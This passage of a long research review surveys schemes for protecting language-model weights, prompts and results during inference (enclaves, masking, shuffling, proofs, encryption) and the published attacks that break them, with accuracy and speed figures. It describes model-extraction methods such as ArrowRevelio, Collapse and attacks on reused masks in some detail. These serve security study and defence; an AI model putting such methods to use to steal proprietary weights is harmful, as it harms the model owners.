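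Known answers are also of little use for attention. The enclave can store answers only for an operation that stays the same, such as multiplication by fixed weights, but the keys and values change with every prompt. The operation must also be linear, which excludes softmax. The combination rule fails even for ReLU, although Shen and colleagues state that it holds for every operation that SOTER can disguise by scaling, including ReLU. ReLU turns 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but it turns their sum, 0, into 0.

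Xue and colleagues also mention having the enclave recompute a random sample of the results. Unless the sample is large, this check can easily miss a change to a few selected numbers.

### Proofs without an enclave

Zero-knowledge proofs can verify a computation without trusted hardware. The server attaches a cryptographic proof to its answer, which the user can check without repeating the computation or seeing the model's weights. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, a system of this kind for language models.

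According to Chen and colleagues, zkLLM's chance of accepting a false result is negligible. Unlike VeriAttn's checks, its guarantee does not depend on an enclave. But the server still sees the prompt, because it runs the model. The server also has to express the model's calculations as equations that a proof can cover, and generating the proof made zkLLM about 100 times slower than VeriAttn on LLaMA-3 8B.

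## Which protections have been broken?

Researchers have broken all four lightweight ways to disguise weights: permutation, scaling, sparse masks and low-rank masks. They have also broken input masks and integrity checks that reuse a small set of stored vectors, as well as a defence that shuffles data before the client computes softmax and other non-linear functions. None of these attacks works on the fresh, uniform masks that Slalom uses for linear layers.

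Some attacks need a public parent model, the openly available model that a company fine-tuned to make its secret one. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the attacker can compare the disguised weights with a close approximation of the originals. Parent models are used by Wang and colleagues in *Game of Arrows*, by Zhou and colleagues, and by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Saini and colleagues don't need one, and neither do Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. The latter are a different team from TransLinkGuard's designers.

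| Study | Date | Protection attacked | Data used in the attack | Public parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | August 2025 | scaling and permutation of weights | disguised weights of linear layers | needed |
| Saini and colleagues | February 2026 | reused masks and test inputs | inputs to linear layers | not needed |
| Li and colleagues | May 2026 | shuffled data shown to the client | intermediate data, including attention data | not needed |
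| Liu and colleagues | August 2026 | ArrowCloak | disguised weights of linear layers | needed |
| Zhou and colleagues | September 2026 | all combinations of the four disguises | disguised weights of linear layers | needed |

All five studies try to recover the model's weights, and Saini and colleagues also defeat an integrity check. None recovers a user's prompt. The four that concern enclaves assume that the enclave is secure, so making its hardware more secure would not stop these attacks.

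### Reused masks and test inputs

To save time, an enclave can build its masks from about ten stored vectors instead of drawing fresh random numbers. This saves more time in larger models. Saini and colleagues calculate that the last feed-forward matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3.1 405B takes up 3.25 GB, and that the enclave would need almost a second to multiply one fresh mask by it. In their tests on LLaMA-3 8B, the whole system ran 37 to 55 times slower with fresh masks than with stored ones.

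This shortcut assumes that random combinations of stored vectors hide data as well as fresh random numbers do. Suppose the enclave stored only the vector (1, 3). Every mask would be a multiple of it, such as (2, 6) or (5, 15), so the second number would always be three times the first. An attacker who noticed this could cancel the mask without knowing its size. With ten stored vectors the pattern is more complicated but still fixed, so an attacker who has seen enough masked data can learn it. Saini and colleagues describe the flaw as a new case of an old cryptographic mistake, reusing secret keys.

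Their attacker owns the device, knows the model's design and the whole protocol, and can read and change everything outside the enclave. This attacker is stronger than an honest-but-curious one, because the attack on confidentiality involves sending chosen data to the enclave. The attacker does not need to know beforehand how many vectors the enclave stores, because the masked data reveal the number.

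Saini and colleagues attacked a simulated system that worked like TransLinkGuard and built its masks from ten stored vectors. Removing the masks exposed the secret permutations, and these in turn exposed the weights. The times below are for one layer:

| Model | Time to recover one layer's secrets |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25.4 minutes |
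| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The program ran on a single thread, so an attacker using more threads could be faster. The attack recovers the weights exactly. The copy of LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on the GSM8K maths questions, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

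The result applies to TransLinkGuard only if it uses stored masks. Saini and colleagues argue that it would need them to run large models efficiently. A version with fresh masks would resist this attack but would be much slower.

SOTER and TSQP use stored vectors in their known-answer integrity checks. Every test input is a combination of the same ten vectors, so an attacker who has watched enough traffic can tell the test inputs from the real data. The accelerator can then return correct results for the tests and falsify all other results.

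Saini and colleagues tested this attack on a simulation of SOTER. They did not test TSQP separately but included it because its check works the same way. In the simulation, normally distributed random numbers replaced the real data, so the evidence is less direct than a test on a running model, although the weakness comes from the stored vectors.

The paper also tested two simple repairs. Using a different random subset of the stored vectors each time only forced the attacker to observe more data. Storing more vectors only increased the time needed, in proportion to their number. In both cases, the success rate still reached 100% once the attacker had enough data. Only fresh masks stopped the attack in these tests, and the paper calls for new protocols that are fast without reusing secrets.

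### ArrowMatch and the direction of weights

ArrowMatch, an attack Wang and colleagues presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, defeats disguises that treat each column of a weight matrix separately. A column is like an arrow, with a length and a direction. Scaling changes only its length and permutation changes only its place in the matrix, so neither hides its direction.

For instance, scaling the column (2, 4) by 10 gives (20, 40), but the second number is still twice the first. If the parent model has a column (2.1, 4.1), the attacker can see that the two columns probably correspond. With thousands of numbers per column, chance matches are unlikely.

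The attacker is an honest-but-curious device owner who can read everything outside the enclave. They also have the public parent model, which existing methods can often identify, and a small amount of labelled data from querying the protected model, less than 1% of the original training set. Wang and colleagues consider access to the parent model a realistic assumption because training a large model from scratch costs so much that most companies fine-tune an existing one. Saini and colleagues point out that attacks of this kind only work on fine-tuned models.

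Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on five disguises, using four models from the BERT, GPT-2 and ViT families and seven datasets. ArrowMatch's copies performed 1.67 times as well as those of an attacker who had no access to the protected weights. Copies made from unprotected weights performed 1.70 times as well, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

One survey of earlier schemes lists SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and KV-Shield among those that leave column directions exposed. GroupCover is the exception because it mixes columns with each other, but the enclave has to do much more work to undo the mixing.

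In the LoRO paper, Xiong and colleagues report a related statistical vulnerability in earlier schemes and an attack that exploits it. According to Zhou and colleagues, this attack also uses the similarity between disguised weights and a public parent model, and it affects permutation, scaling and sparse masks.

Both teams responded with masks that change every weight. Xiong and colleagues proposed LoRO, and Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak. The secret vector that ArrowCloak adds to the columns also changes their directions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ArrowMatch gained only about 10% more from a model protected by ArrowCloak than from one that ran entirely in the enclave.

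### The dispute over ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues also argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. In LWE, an attacker must solve a large system of equations modulo some number, where each equation contains a small random error. No one knows an efficient way to do this when the parameters are well chosen.

Liu and colleagues found several gaps in this argument. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, Wang and colleagues would have to prove that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. They instead showed that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a form that resembles LWE. A problem can resemble a hard one and still be easy. For example, finding a factor of an even number is a factoring problem, but it is easy because two is always a factor.

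The conversion to whole numbers is also faulty. ArrowCloak's argument leaves out the rescaling that Slalom's enclave does after each multiplication, so the two sides of its equation no longer match. LWE also requires errors that are independent of the public numbers in the equations, but in ArrowCloak the errors and the public numbers depend on the same secret weights.

Liu and colleagues write that the July 2026 paper MOSAIC had already questioned the LWE argument but did not include a practical attack. They note that a failed proof does not make a scheme breakable, so they also attacked ArrowCloak directly.

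The ArrowRevelio attack works because every column contains some multiple of the same secret vector. An attacker can't tell the mask from the weights in a single column, but can find the shared vector by looking at the whole matrix. Removing the vector's effect exposes the directions of the columns again, and the attacker can then match them with the parent model's.

ArrowRevelio needs less than ArrowMatch. The attacker uses only the parent model and the disguised weights, without querying the protected model or collecting training data. On BERT, the complete attack took about 12 seconds.

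Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task, drawing ArrowCloak's secret numbers in the same way as its published code. They identified the correct position of at least 99.92% of the columns in every case. The results for the four models with a standard task score were:

| Model and task | Original's score | Copy's score | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, image classification | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
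| BERT, sentiment of film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, sentiment of film reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The other two were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. One drew emoji, and its copy reproduced the main subject of each picture but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds. Small errors in the weights can add up over the many steps such a model takes to draw a picture.

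Wang and colleagues had supported their LWE argument by checking that the differences between public and secret weights roughly followed a normal distribution. Liu and colleagues found that this holds only for some models. All 73 protected layers of BERT passed the test, compared with 1 of 48 in the ViT image classifier and none in Stable Diffusion. Passing the test did not protect BERT, because the attack still recovered the position of every column.

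ArrowRevelio requires the exact parent model. When Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 with an independently trained model of the same design in place of the parent, it placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly. The copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, on a task where random guessing would score about 50%. However, an attacker can tell whether a candidate parent is the right one without knowing the secret weights, because the correct parent produces much clearer matches.

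The obvious repair is to use more secret vectors, which means a mask of higher rank. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. They also calculated how much arithmetic the enclave needs to remove the mask, compared with running all the protected matrix multiplications itself:

| Secret vectors in the mask | Columns placed correctly | Copy's agreement with the original | Enclave's work, compared with no offloading |
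|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Only the last setting makes the copy useless, and with that setting offloading no longer saves the enclave any arithmetic. These are operation counts, not measured times, so actual delays could differ. Even so, a setting that is both safe and efficient seems unlikely.

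### Collapse and combinations of disguises

After ArrowCloak, Zhou and colleagues used an attack called Collapse to test whether a better combination of the four disguises could be secure. They had already proved that every efficient combination has the same general form, so they could attack that form instead of inventing a new attack for each scheme.

Like ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio, Collapse exploits the directions of the columns. A sparse mask alters so few weights that a column's direction barely changes. A low-rank mask affects only a few of the many dimensions in which a column can point. Adding permutation and scaling does not fix these weaknesses, because neither operation combines one column with another.

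The attacker is again an honest-but-curious device owner with the public parent and up to 1% of the training data. They also record several disguised versions of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues tested BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in ten combinations of model and task. The average accuracy of the copies was:

| Disguise | Copy trained directly from the disguised weights | Copy made with Collapse |
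|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| General form with all four disguises | 39.7% | 90.0% |

An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 91.1%, and one who trained the public parent on the same small dataset reached 62.5%. Training from the disguised weights is therefore worse for an attacker than training from the public parent. This helps explain why the designers' tests could be reassuring. TransLinkGuard, for example, found that the shuffled weights hardly helped an attacker who copied and trained them. But Collapse shows that the same weights are very useful to an attacker who first undoes the disguise.

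Zhou and colleagues applied each scheme's transformation to the weights but did not run the complete systems. They ran each experiment once, and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. But the copies were on average within about one percentage point of the unprotected model, so random variation is unlikely to change the conclusion.

The study also casts doubt on changing the disguise regularly, as SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak do. Each new version hides different aspects of the same weights, so an attacker who compares several may learn more than from one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more frequent changes can make a model easier to steal. Keeping the disguise fixed does not solve the problem either, since Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak using a single version.

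Zhou and colleagues did not test two other schemes, GroupCover and ShadowNet. They consider GroupCover stronger because it mixes columns, but it chooses which columns to mix by similarity, so the public parent may help an attacker guess the groups. ShadowNet gives the accelerator some information about its masks, which they expect to help an attacker too.

### A repair that only one attack has tested

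Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that combines each column with another column and each row with another row. For example, adding twice the column (1, 3) to the column (2, 4) gives (4, 10), which points in a different direction from both. Each column is mixed with only a few others, so the enclave can undo the mixing with little computation.

Against this disguise, the copies made with Collapse had an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as copies made without the protected weights, but the two differed greatly in some cases. On an image task, the copy of ViT had an accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 68.4% for one made without the weights. On a sentiment task, the copy of the smaller Qwen model had 66.9%, compared with 51.2% without the weights. It is unclear whether the attacker learned something from the weights in the Qwen case or the difference arose by chance.

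This result comes from running the existing version of Collapse with the same settings, without adapting it to the new disguise. The paper claims neither a formal guarantee nor general security, and leaves attacks designed for the new disguise to future work. Similarly, ArrowCloak resisted ArrowMatch, the attack it was built to stop, but not a later attack aimed at its own structure.

### Shuffled data in plaintext

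Li and colleagues studied systems that use cryptography instead of an enclave. The model provider wants to hide the weights, and the client wants to hide the prompt. Softmax, normalisation and activation functions account for 75–90% of the delay in such systems, so some systems let the client compute them in plaintext. To protect the weights, these systems show the client the intermediate data only in a secret order that changes with every request. PermLLM and CENTAUR use this defence.

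The attacker is a client who follows the protocol, chooses the prompts and knows the model's design. They don't need a public parent model, so the attack also threatens models a company trained from scratch.

Li and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat shuffling without guessing the original order. The designers had argued that there were too many possible orders to guess, since even 100 numbers can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁷ ways. But shuffling leaves the numbers themselves unchanged, so an attacker can match differently shuffled versions of almost identical data with each other. Once the data are in a consistent order, even an unknown one, the attacker can work out the weights.

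The rows and columns of the recovered weight matrices are also in an unknown order, but this does not matter to the attacker because the orders of successive layers cancel, as they do in STIP. The copy computes the same results as the original, apart from small numerical errors.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. At the usual numerical precision, they matched over 99% of the numbers correctly. They then measured the copies' perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a lower value means that the model predicts the text better:

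| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after up to six minutes of further training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Without training, the copies were clearly worse than the originals, so the small errors in the weights mattered. But a few minutes of training is far too little to build such a model from scratch, so most of the copies' ability came from the stolen weights.

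They estimate that the necessary queries would cost about $1 at ordinary commercial prices. Cryptographic inference takes much more computation, so a real provider would probably charge more. Model size is a more important limit, because the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow, and both test models are tiny compared with today's leading ones. Li and colleagues argue that small models are enough to reveal the weakness, but their results do not show how well the attack would work on a model with billions of parameters.

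This study is the only one of the five that uses data from inside attention, and even its target is the weights. *Hidden No More* (2025) examines permuted hidden states in terms of user privacy.

### Attention schemes outside these tests

None of the five studies tests GELO, Talaria, Bifrost, SecureInfer, Amulet, KV-Cloak or TwinShield's protocols for attention products and exponentials. They also do not test VeriAttn's integrity checks or TwinShield's U-Verify. The main evidence that most of these systems are secure is therefore their designers' own arguments and experiments.

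The results above don't necessarily apply to these schemes. TwinShield, for example, also relies on a large number of possible arrangements, but it shuffles masked numbers, whereas Li and colleagues worked with true values. Their attack shows that having many possible arrangements is not enough to prove a scheme secure, but it does not show that TwinShield is insecure.

The absence of a published attack is also weak evidence of security, because most of these systems date from 2025 or 2026. Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak about a year after it was published, and Saini and colleagues attacked SOTER's integrity check more than three years after it was published.

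## What do these protections cost in accuracy and speed?

Most published systems change a model's answers very little. TwinShield has the largest reported accuracy loss, up to 1.9%, because it converts the model's numbers to a limited whole-number format.

The slowdown is harder to state because the papers use different baselines. STIP added 12% to the latency of a large model in production, while Amulet makes GPT-2 take about 2.9 times as long as on an unprotected GPU. TwinShield and VeriAttn compare their systems with much slower enclaves, so their results show how much time offloading saves, but not how much slower the protected model is than an unprotected one on an ordinary GPU.

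### The limited range of whole numbers

TwinShield uses Slalom's whole-number format, with 8 fractional bits per number. A product of two such numbers has 16 fractional bits, so results must stay between about −128 and 128, since 2²³ / 2¹⁶ = 128.

Only the final sum has to stay within this range. Suppose a calculation adds 100, 60 and −50. The first two make 160, which wraps round to −96. Subtracting 50 gives −146, which wraps round again to 110, the correct answer. But if the terms are 72 and 60, the total of 132 wraps round to −124. The enclave cannot detect the error, because −124 is a valid result. In attention, such an error would turn the highest score in a row into one of the lowest, and softmax would give that token almost no weight.

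Attention scores have an even narrower range if the enclave divides them by √d after the multiplication, where d is the number of entries in each query. In LLaMA-7B, d is 128, so the scores that reach softmax cannot exceed 128/√128, or about 11.3. In BERT, d is 64, so the limit is 128/√64, or 16.

Fewer fractional bits would widen the range but make the rounding coarser. With 6 bits instead of 8, results could reach 2,048, but the steps between neighbouring numbers would grow from 1/256 to 1/64. With 10 bits, the steps would shrink to 1/1,024, but results could only reach 8. Rounding affects small weights most. At 8 bits, a weight of 0.02 becomes 5/256, which is about 2% too small, and a weight below 1/512 becomes zero.

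Xue and colleagues measured the effect of this format on four models. Accuracy fell by at most 1.9% for ViT and CLIP, which classified images, and BERT, which classified film reviews by sentiment. For LLaMA-7B, they used a ready-made 8-bit version, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by up to 0.21 (lower is better). They nevertheless say TwinShield's speedup comes "without sacrificing accuracy". Yuan and colleagues, who designed STIP, argue that even a slight loss can put a commercial model behind its competitors.

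The range may become a greater problem in larger models. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, point out that outliers, numbers far above the average, give larger models a wider range of intermediate values. Xue and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion parameters, so they did not test whether 8 fractional bits leave enough room in a model ten times that size.

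### Rounding in floating-point arithmetic

Systems that keep ordinary floating-point numbers avoid this fixed range, but their extra steps add rounding errors. Belikov and Fedotov compared Llama 2 7B with and without GELO on 1,000 samples of web text. They mixed the data for the Q, K, V and output projections and recorded how often both versions gave the same token the highest score:

| Number format | Same top token | Mean squared difference between scores |
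|---|---|---|
| float32 | 100% | 0.00000000009 |
| float16 | 99.85% | 0.00004 |
| bfloat16 | 98.80% | 0.0018 |

Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but float16 keeps 11 significant binary digits and bfloat16 keeps only 8. In bfloat16, about one prediction in 84 differed from the original. If these differences occurred at random, a 58-token answer would have an even chance of matching the original throughout.

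Small rounding errors change the top token only when two tokens have similar scores, so a different answer is not necessarily worse. Belikov and Fedotov conclude that the output does not get worse in practice, but they measured agreement rather than the quality of complete answers. They also do not say whether the test included GELO's long shield vectors, which could increase rounding errors.

VeriAttn does not mask the data, so it adds fewer steps that could cause rounding. In Chen and colleagues' tolerance test, rounding never changed the top token. The largest difference in any score was 0.0031, which could change the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by at most about 0.6%.

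Huang and colleagues report that Talaria's responses were identical to the original model's on all four of their datasets, with the same random seed in both runs. Talaria's masks cancel exactly in whole-number arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic their size is a compromise between secrecy and rounding errors. Huang and colleagues prove that an attacker can tell two hidden states apart with a probability of at most

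½ + ½ · D/λ

where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two states and λ is the width of the range from which the enclave draws each mask value. For D = 10, the limit is 55% with λ = 100 and 50.5% with λ = 1,000.

This proof assumes that the masks cover every direction, but Talaria's masks do not. Huang and colleagues report neither the range of the masks nor the number format for the output test, so it is unclear how large a mask the model can tolerate. Identical text also does not prove that the underlying numbers were identical, as the VeriAttn tests illustrate.

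With Amulet, rounding errors build up from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, they reached 0.017 in the output. Mao and colleagues reduced them to less than a millionth by adding a normalisation layer at the end. The predicted class stayed the same in every test on 12 models, including BERT and four sizes of GPT-2. On one set of small images, ResNet-18 was 95.27% accurate both with Amulet and without protection, and 94.75% accurate with TSQP.

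The added normalisation keeps the outputs in the same order, so it does not change which class ranks first. But it changes the gaps between them, which would affect a language model that samples its next token from the probabilities. Mao and colleagues tested the transformers only on classifying the sentiment of sentences, not on generating text.

STIP's results are exact because permutations do not change any values. Nayan and colleagues found that the distribution of SecureInfer's output scores closely matched the original, with small shifts that they attribute to floating-point precision. That comparison does not measure accuracy on a task, and SecureInfer deliberately changes its outputs slightly to hinder copying.

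### Reported running times

| System | What it protects | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinShield | user's data and correct results | LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text; SGX and A40 GPU | enclave alone: 113.4 s; only linear layers offloaded: 75.28 s | 18.60 s |
| VeriAttn, prefill | correct results | four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters; 6,000-token prompt; TDX and H20 GPU | enclave alone; split with softmax in the enclave | 3.14–5.19 times as fast as the enclave; 2.60–3.38 times as fast as the split |
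| VeriAttn, decoding | correct results | same models and hardware; 10,000 output tokens | same | 2.21–3.15 times as fast as the enclave; 3.86–5.42 times as fast as the split |
| GELO | user's text | random data sent between two GPUs; 64 to 8,192 tokens; offloaded step only | same offloading without mixing | 20–50% more time |
| Talaria | user's text and weights | Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters; 100 output tokens; SEV and confidential GPUs | a separate protected copy of the model for each client | lower latency, shown in graphs |
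| SecureInfer | weights | four-layer LLaMA-2; 300 input and 50 output tokens; SGX and RTX 4090 GPU | GPU alone: 17.40 tokens/s; enclave alone: 1.81 tokens/s | 8.44 tokens/s |
| Amulet | weights | four sizes of GPT-2; single sentences; laptop with SGX and an 8 GB GPU | unprotected GPU | about 2.9 times the latency |
| STIP | user's text and weights | LLaMA2-7B | unprotected cloud inference | 31.7 ms, described as comparable |
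| STIP | user's text and weights | 70-billion-parameter model; three months in production | same service without STIP | 12% more latency |

These results cannot be used to rank the systems because their protections and baselines differ. VeriAttn, for example, hides neither the prompt nor the weights, so it avoids the work of masking them. SecureInfer looks fast compared with an enclave, at 4.7 times the speed, but slow compared with a GPU, at only half the speed.

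### Comparisons with an enclave

TwinShield runs LLaMA-7B 6.1 times as fast as the enclave alone and 4.0 times as fast as offloading only the linear layers. All three measurements include protection against wrong results. Without its integrity check, TwinShield took 14.77 seconds, so the check added 26% to the running time. On CLIP, the check added 77%.

Offloading both the attention products and softmax saves more time than offloading either one. With both offloaded and the integrity check running, BERT took 0.216 seconds for 128 tokens, compared with 1.294 seconds in the enclave alone.

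TwinShield's speedup over the enclave grows with the length of the text. For BERT with the integrity check, it rose from 2.8 times at 64 tokens to 10.7 times at 256. Xue and colleagues say this is because the work TwinShield moves out of the enclave grows faster than the work that stays in it.

SGX also slows the baseline. On a single core of the same processor outside the enclave, TwinShield made BERT only 3.8 times as fast, instead of 6.0. The speedup depends on the accelerator too. With the Xilinx Alveo U280, a reprogrammable chip, TwinShield was 1.93 to 3.25 times as fast as the enclave, and with a Google TPU it was 7.43 to 10.91 times as fast. Xue and colleagues' table of complete running times does not include an unprotected GPU.

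VeriAttn's speedups over a TDX enclave are in a similar range, although it does not add or remove masks. In decoding, its speedup over the split was larger than over the enclave alone, because the split had to keep moving data that did not fit in the GPU's cache.

### Comparisons with an unprotected GPU

Amulet's latency stayed at about 2.9 times that of an unprotected GPU from the smallest version of GPT-2 to the largest, because larger models need no more exchanges with the enclave. Most of the extra time comes from non-linear functions such as GELU, which requires four additional matrix multiplications and an operation that enlarges the matrix. Linear layers require no additional arithmetic.

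On image networks, Amulet was 8 to 9 times as fast as an enclave running the whole model. The transformers could not be compared this way because they did not fit into the laptop's SGX enclave. On all models tested, Amulet was 1.5 to 3 times as fast as TSQP and TEESlice, which exchange data with the enclave in every layer.

SecureInfer produced about half as many tokens per second as the GPU alone, but the GPU baseline was slow. An RTX 4090 generated only 17.4 tokens per second with a four-layer model. By comparison, Nayan and colleagues cite 5 to 20 tokens per second for compressed models such as the 32-layer LLaMA-2 7B on small edge devices.

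The GPU alone took 57.41 milliseconds for the first token and 57.46 for each later one, although the first requires processing the whole 300-token prompt. Fixed overheads or repeated processing of the text may therefore have taken up most of the running time. In a faster implementation, the enclave's work would make up a larger share of the total, so SecureInfer could fall further behind an unprotected GPU.

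SecureInfer is one of the few systems with published energy figures. It used 4.6 times as much energy per token as the GPU alone with one layer, and 1.8 times as much with four layers.

STIP comes closest to unprotected speed because the server runs ordinary inference on a shuffled model. The user's device and the server exchange data once per token, whereas in the cryptographic protocols that Yuan and colleagues compare with STIP, the number of messages also grows with the number of layers. STIP's optional enclave steps, which protect the weights from someone who controls the device, added 9.38% to the latency of a 70-billion-parameter model.

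### What GELO's benchmark measures

Belikov and Fedotov measured the 20–30% overhead in their paper's summary on one offloaded operation, not on a complete language model. They sent random data between two processes on different GPUs and timed the operation with and without mixing. They left complete tests to future research because building GELO into a real serving system would have taken too much engineering work for their study.

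Mixing added about 20% to the processing time at 256 and 512 tokens, and 50% at 8,192 tokens, where the time rose from 358 to 538 milliseconds. The computation needed to generate the random matrix grows with the cube of the number of tokens, so it becomes the main overhead in large batches.

Their breakdown for 512 tokens shows where the time went:

| Step | With GELO | Without mixing |
|---|---|---|
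| Generating the random matrix | 2.32 ms | none |
| Mixing and unmixing | 0.47 ms | none |
| Multiplication on the accelerator | 0.44 ms | 0.44 ms |
| Copying data | 14.19 ms | 14.12 ms |
| Total | 17.42 ms | 14.57 ms |

Copying took 97% of the baseline running time, so even a lot of extra computation would add only a modest percentage to the total. The protection took 2.79 milliseconds, over six times as long as the multiplication it made possible. Mixing and unmixing alone, without generating the matrix, took slightly longer than the multiplication.

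GELO is intended for a setting where the trusted side is a confidential GPU. If that GPU is about as fast as the accelerator, it could finish this multiplication sooner by doing it alone. The benchmark therefore shows that mixing adds little time to a slow transfer, but it doesn't show that offloading increases a cluster's capacity.

### Preparation and memory

Several published times leave out work the enclave does before a request arrives. TwinShield takes 5.8 milliseconds to prepare its exponentials for 256 tokens. If that time is for a single head, preparing all 144 heads of BERT would take 0.84 seconds per input. The masks for the attention products are much quicker to prepare, at 0.17 milliseconds for one product.

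Amulet takes 4.48 seconds to disguise the smallest GPT-2 model for the first time. Each later request needs new random material for the input and the non-linear layers, which takes another 0.72 seconds. Mao and colleagues expect devices to prepare this material while idle, but users would have to wait for it on a device with a steady stream of requests.

Amulet's disguised models also need more storage, because each non-linear function becomes several large matrices. ResNet-152, an image network, grew from 223 to 677 MB. The extra data can stay in ordinary memory, so it does not use the enclave's limited space.

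Talaria needs much more protected memory. With Qwen3-8B and a context of about 4,000 tokens, its enclave takes up 12.1 GB, compared with 19.9 GB for running the whole model inside. Each client has a separate enclave, so 32 clients with short prompts, at 8.3 GB each, would need about 266 GB in total.

### Longer texts and more users

Most of the tests used short texts. TwinShield's main result for BERT is for 128 tokens, SecureInfer's test used a 300-token prompt, and Huang and colleagues measured Talaria's delay before the first token for prompts of 64 to 256 tokens. A 6,000-token prompt has about 550 times as many attention scores as a 256-token prompt. VeriAttn is the only system in the table with published timings of a complete model for thousands of tokens.

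Commercial services also combine requests from many users to keep their GPUs busy. Chen and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and Nayan and colleagues all timed complete models with one request at a time. Chen and colleagues also timed attention alone with five requests together. In prefill, VeriAttn was 3.02 to 3.52 times as fast as the enclave, almost the same as with one request. They expect VeriAttn to work with existing scheduling software, which groups requests before attention begins, but they did not test this.

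Huang and colleagues tested Talaria with up to 32 clients, each sending ten prompts. The baseline loads a separate copy of the model for every client, and its latency rose steeply as clients were added because the machine kept switching between copies. Talaria avoids this duplication, but it cannot process different clients' prompts together because each request runs in its own enclave. As a result, the first token takes longer than in an unprotected service.

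STIP's three-month trial is the only result in the table from a service in regular use, and it is strong evidence that the extra latency is acceptable in practice. Yuan and colleagues also state that no major privacy incidents were reported, but this is little evidence of secrecy, because an honest-but-curious operator who copied data would leave no obvious trace.

### Inference on encrypted data

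Park and colleagues used homomorphic encryption to run Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 GPUs with 4,096 input tokens. Processing the prompt took 85 seconds, and generating each output token took 33 seconds. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take about 56 minutes.

Only the last 128 of the 4,096 tokens were encrypted, and the server processed the rest in plaintext. This setup suits a long public document followed by a short private question. An attention score is secret if either of its two tokens is secret. Since tokens attend only to earlier ones, about 516,000 of the 8.4 million scores per head (6%) were secret. Encrypting the whole prompt would require about 16 times as many encrypted scores.

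Park and colleagues list earlier results for fully encrypted prompts:

| Model | Input tokens | Hardware | Time for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 128 | one A100 | 602 s |
| Llama-3-8B (MOAI) | 8 | one A100 | 225 s |
| Llama-3-8B (NEXUS) | 8 | four A100s | 52 s per token |
| Llama-3-8B | 128 | eight H100s | 295 s |
| Llama-3-8B | 128 | eight B200s | 134 s |

TwinShield processed the same number of tokens with BERT in 0.216 seconds, about 2,800 times as fast as the encrypted version. The two systems ran on different hardware. Their guarantees also differ, because TwinShield relies on an enclave and an argument about shuffled masks, while encrypted inference relies on established cryptography.

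The encryption scheme, CKKS, supports only addition and multiplication, so polynomials have to replace softmax and other non-linear functions. Outliers make this slower because the polynomial must be accurate over a wider range, which requires more terms. Refreshing the encrypted numbers takes the most computation of any CKKS operation.

Park and colleagues reduced outliers without retraining the model by adding special tokens before the prompt and rotating the data. They also designed the attention calculation so that it rarely needs to refresh a number.

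Protocols that split the calculation among several parties also require those parties to exchange a lot of data. Yuan and colleagues cite 25 minutes and 90 GiB of traffic to generate a single GPT-2 token with CipherGPT, which combines this approach with homomorphic encryption. Puma takes about 5 minutes and 2 GiB with LLaMA2-7B. The traffic alone could make such protocols unusable on an ordinary home connection.

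### Proofs and confidential GPUs

Zero-knowledge proofs are also slow. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, zkLLM took roughly 100 times as long as VeriAttn for the first token and each later one. This gap is easier to interpret than most because both systems are designed to detect wrong results.

A confidential GPU that runs the whole model is much faster than any of these cryptographic methods. Its published overheads are about 15–17% on the H100 and 1–7.5% on well-configured Blackwell GPUs. SecureInfer had 51% lower throughput than its unprotected GPU baseline, and Amulet added about 190% to GPT-2's latency.

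Those two systems are meant for phones, laptops and similar devices, where a confidential GPU is usually unavailable. In data centres that have confidential GPUs, STIP's 12% is the only published figure in the table for a complete model that is close to the figures for those GPUs, and STIP needs no special GPU. The published comparisons for TwinShield and VeriAttn don't include confidential GPUs.

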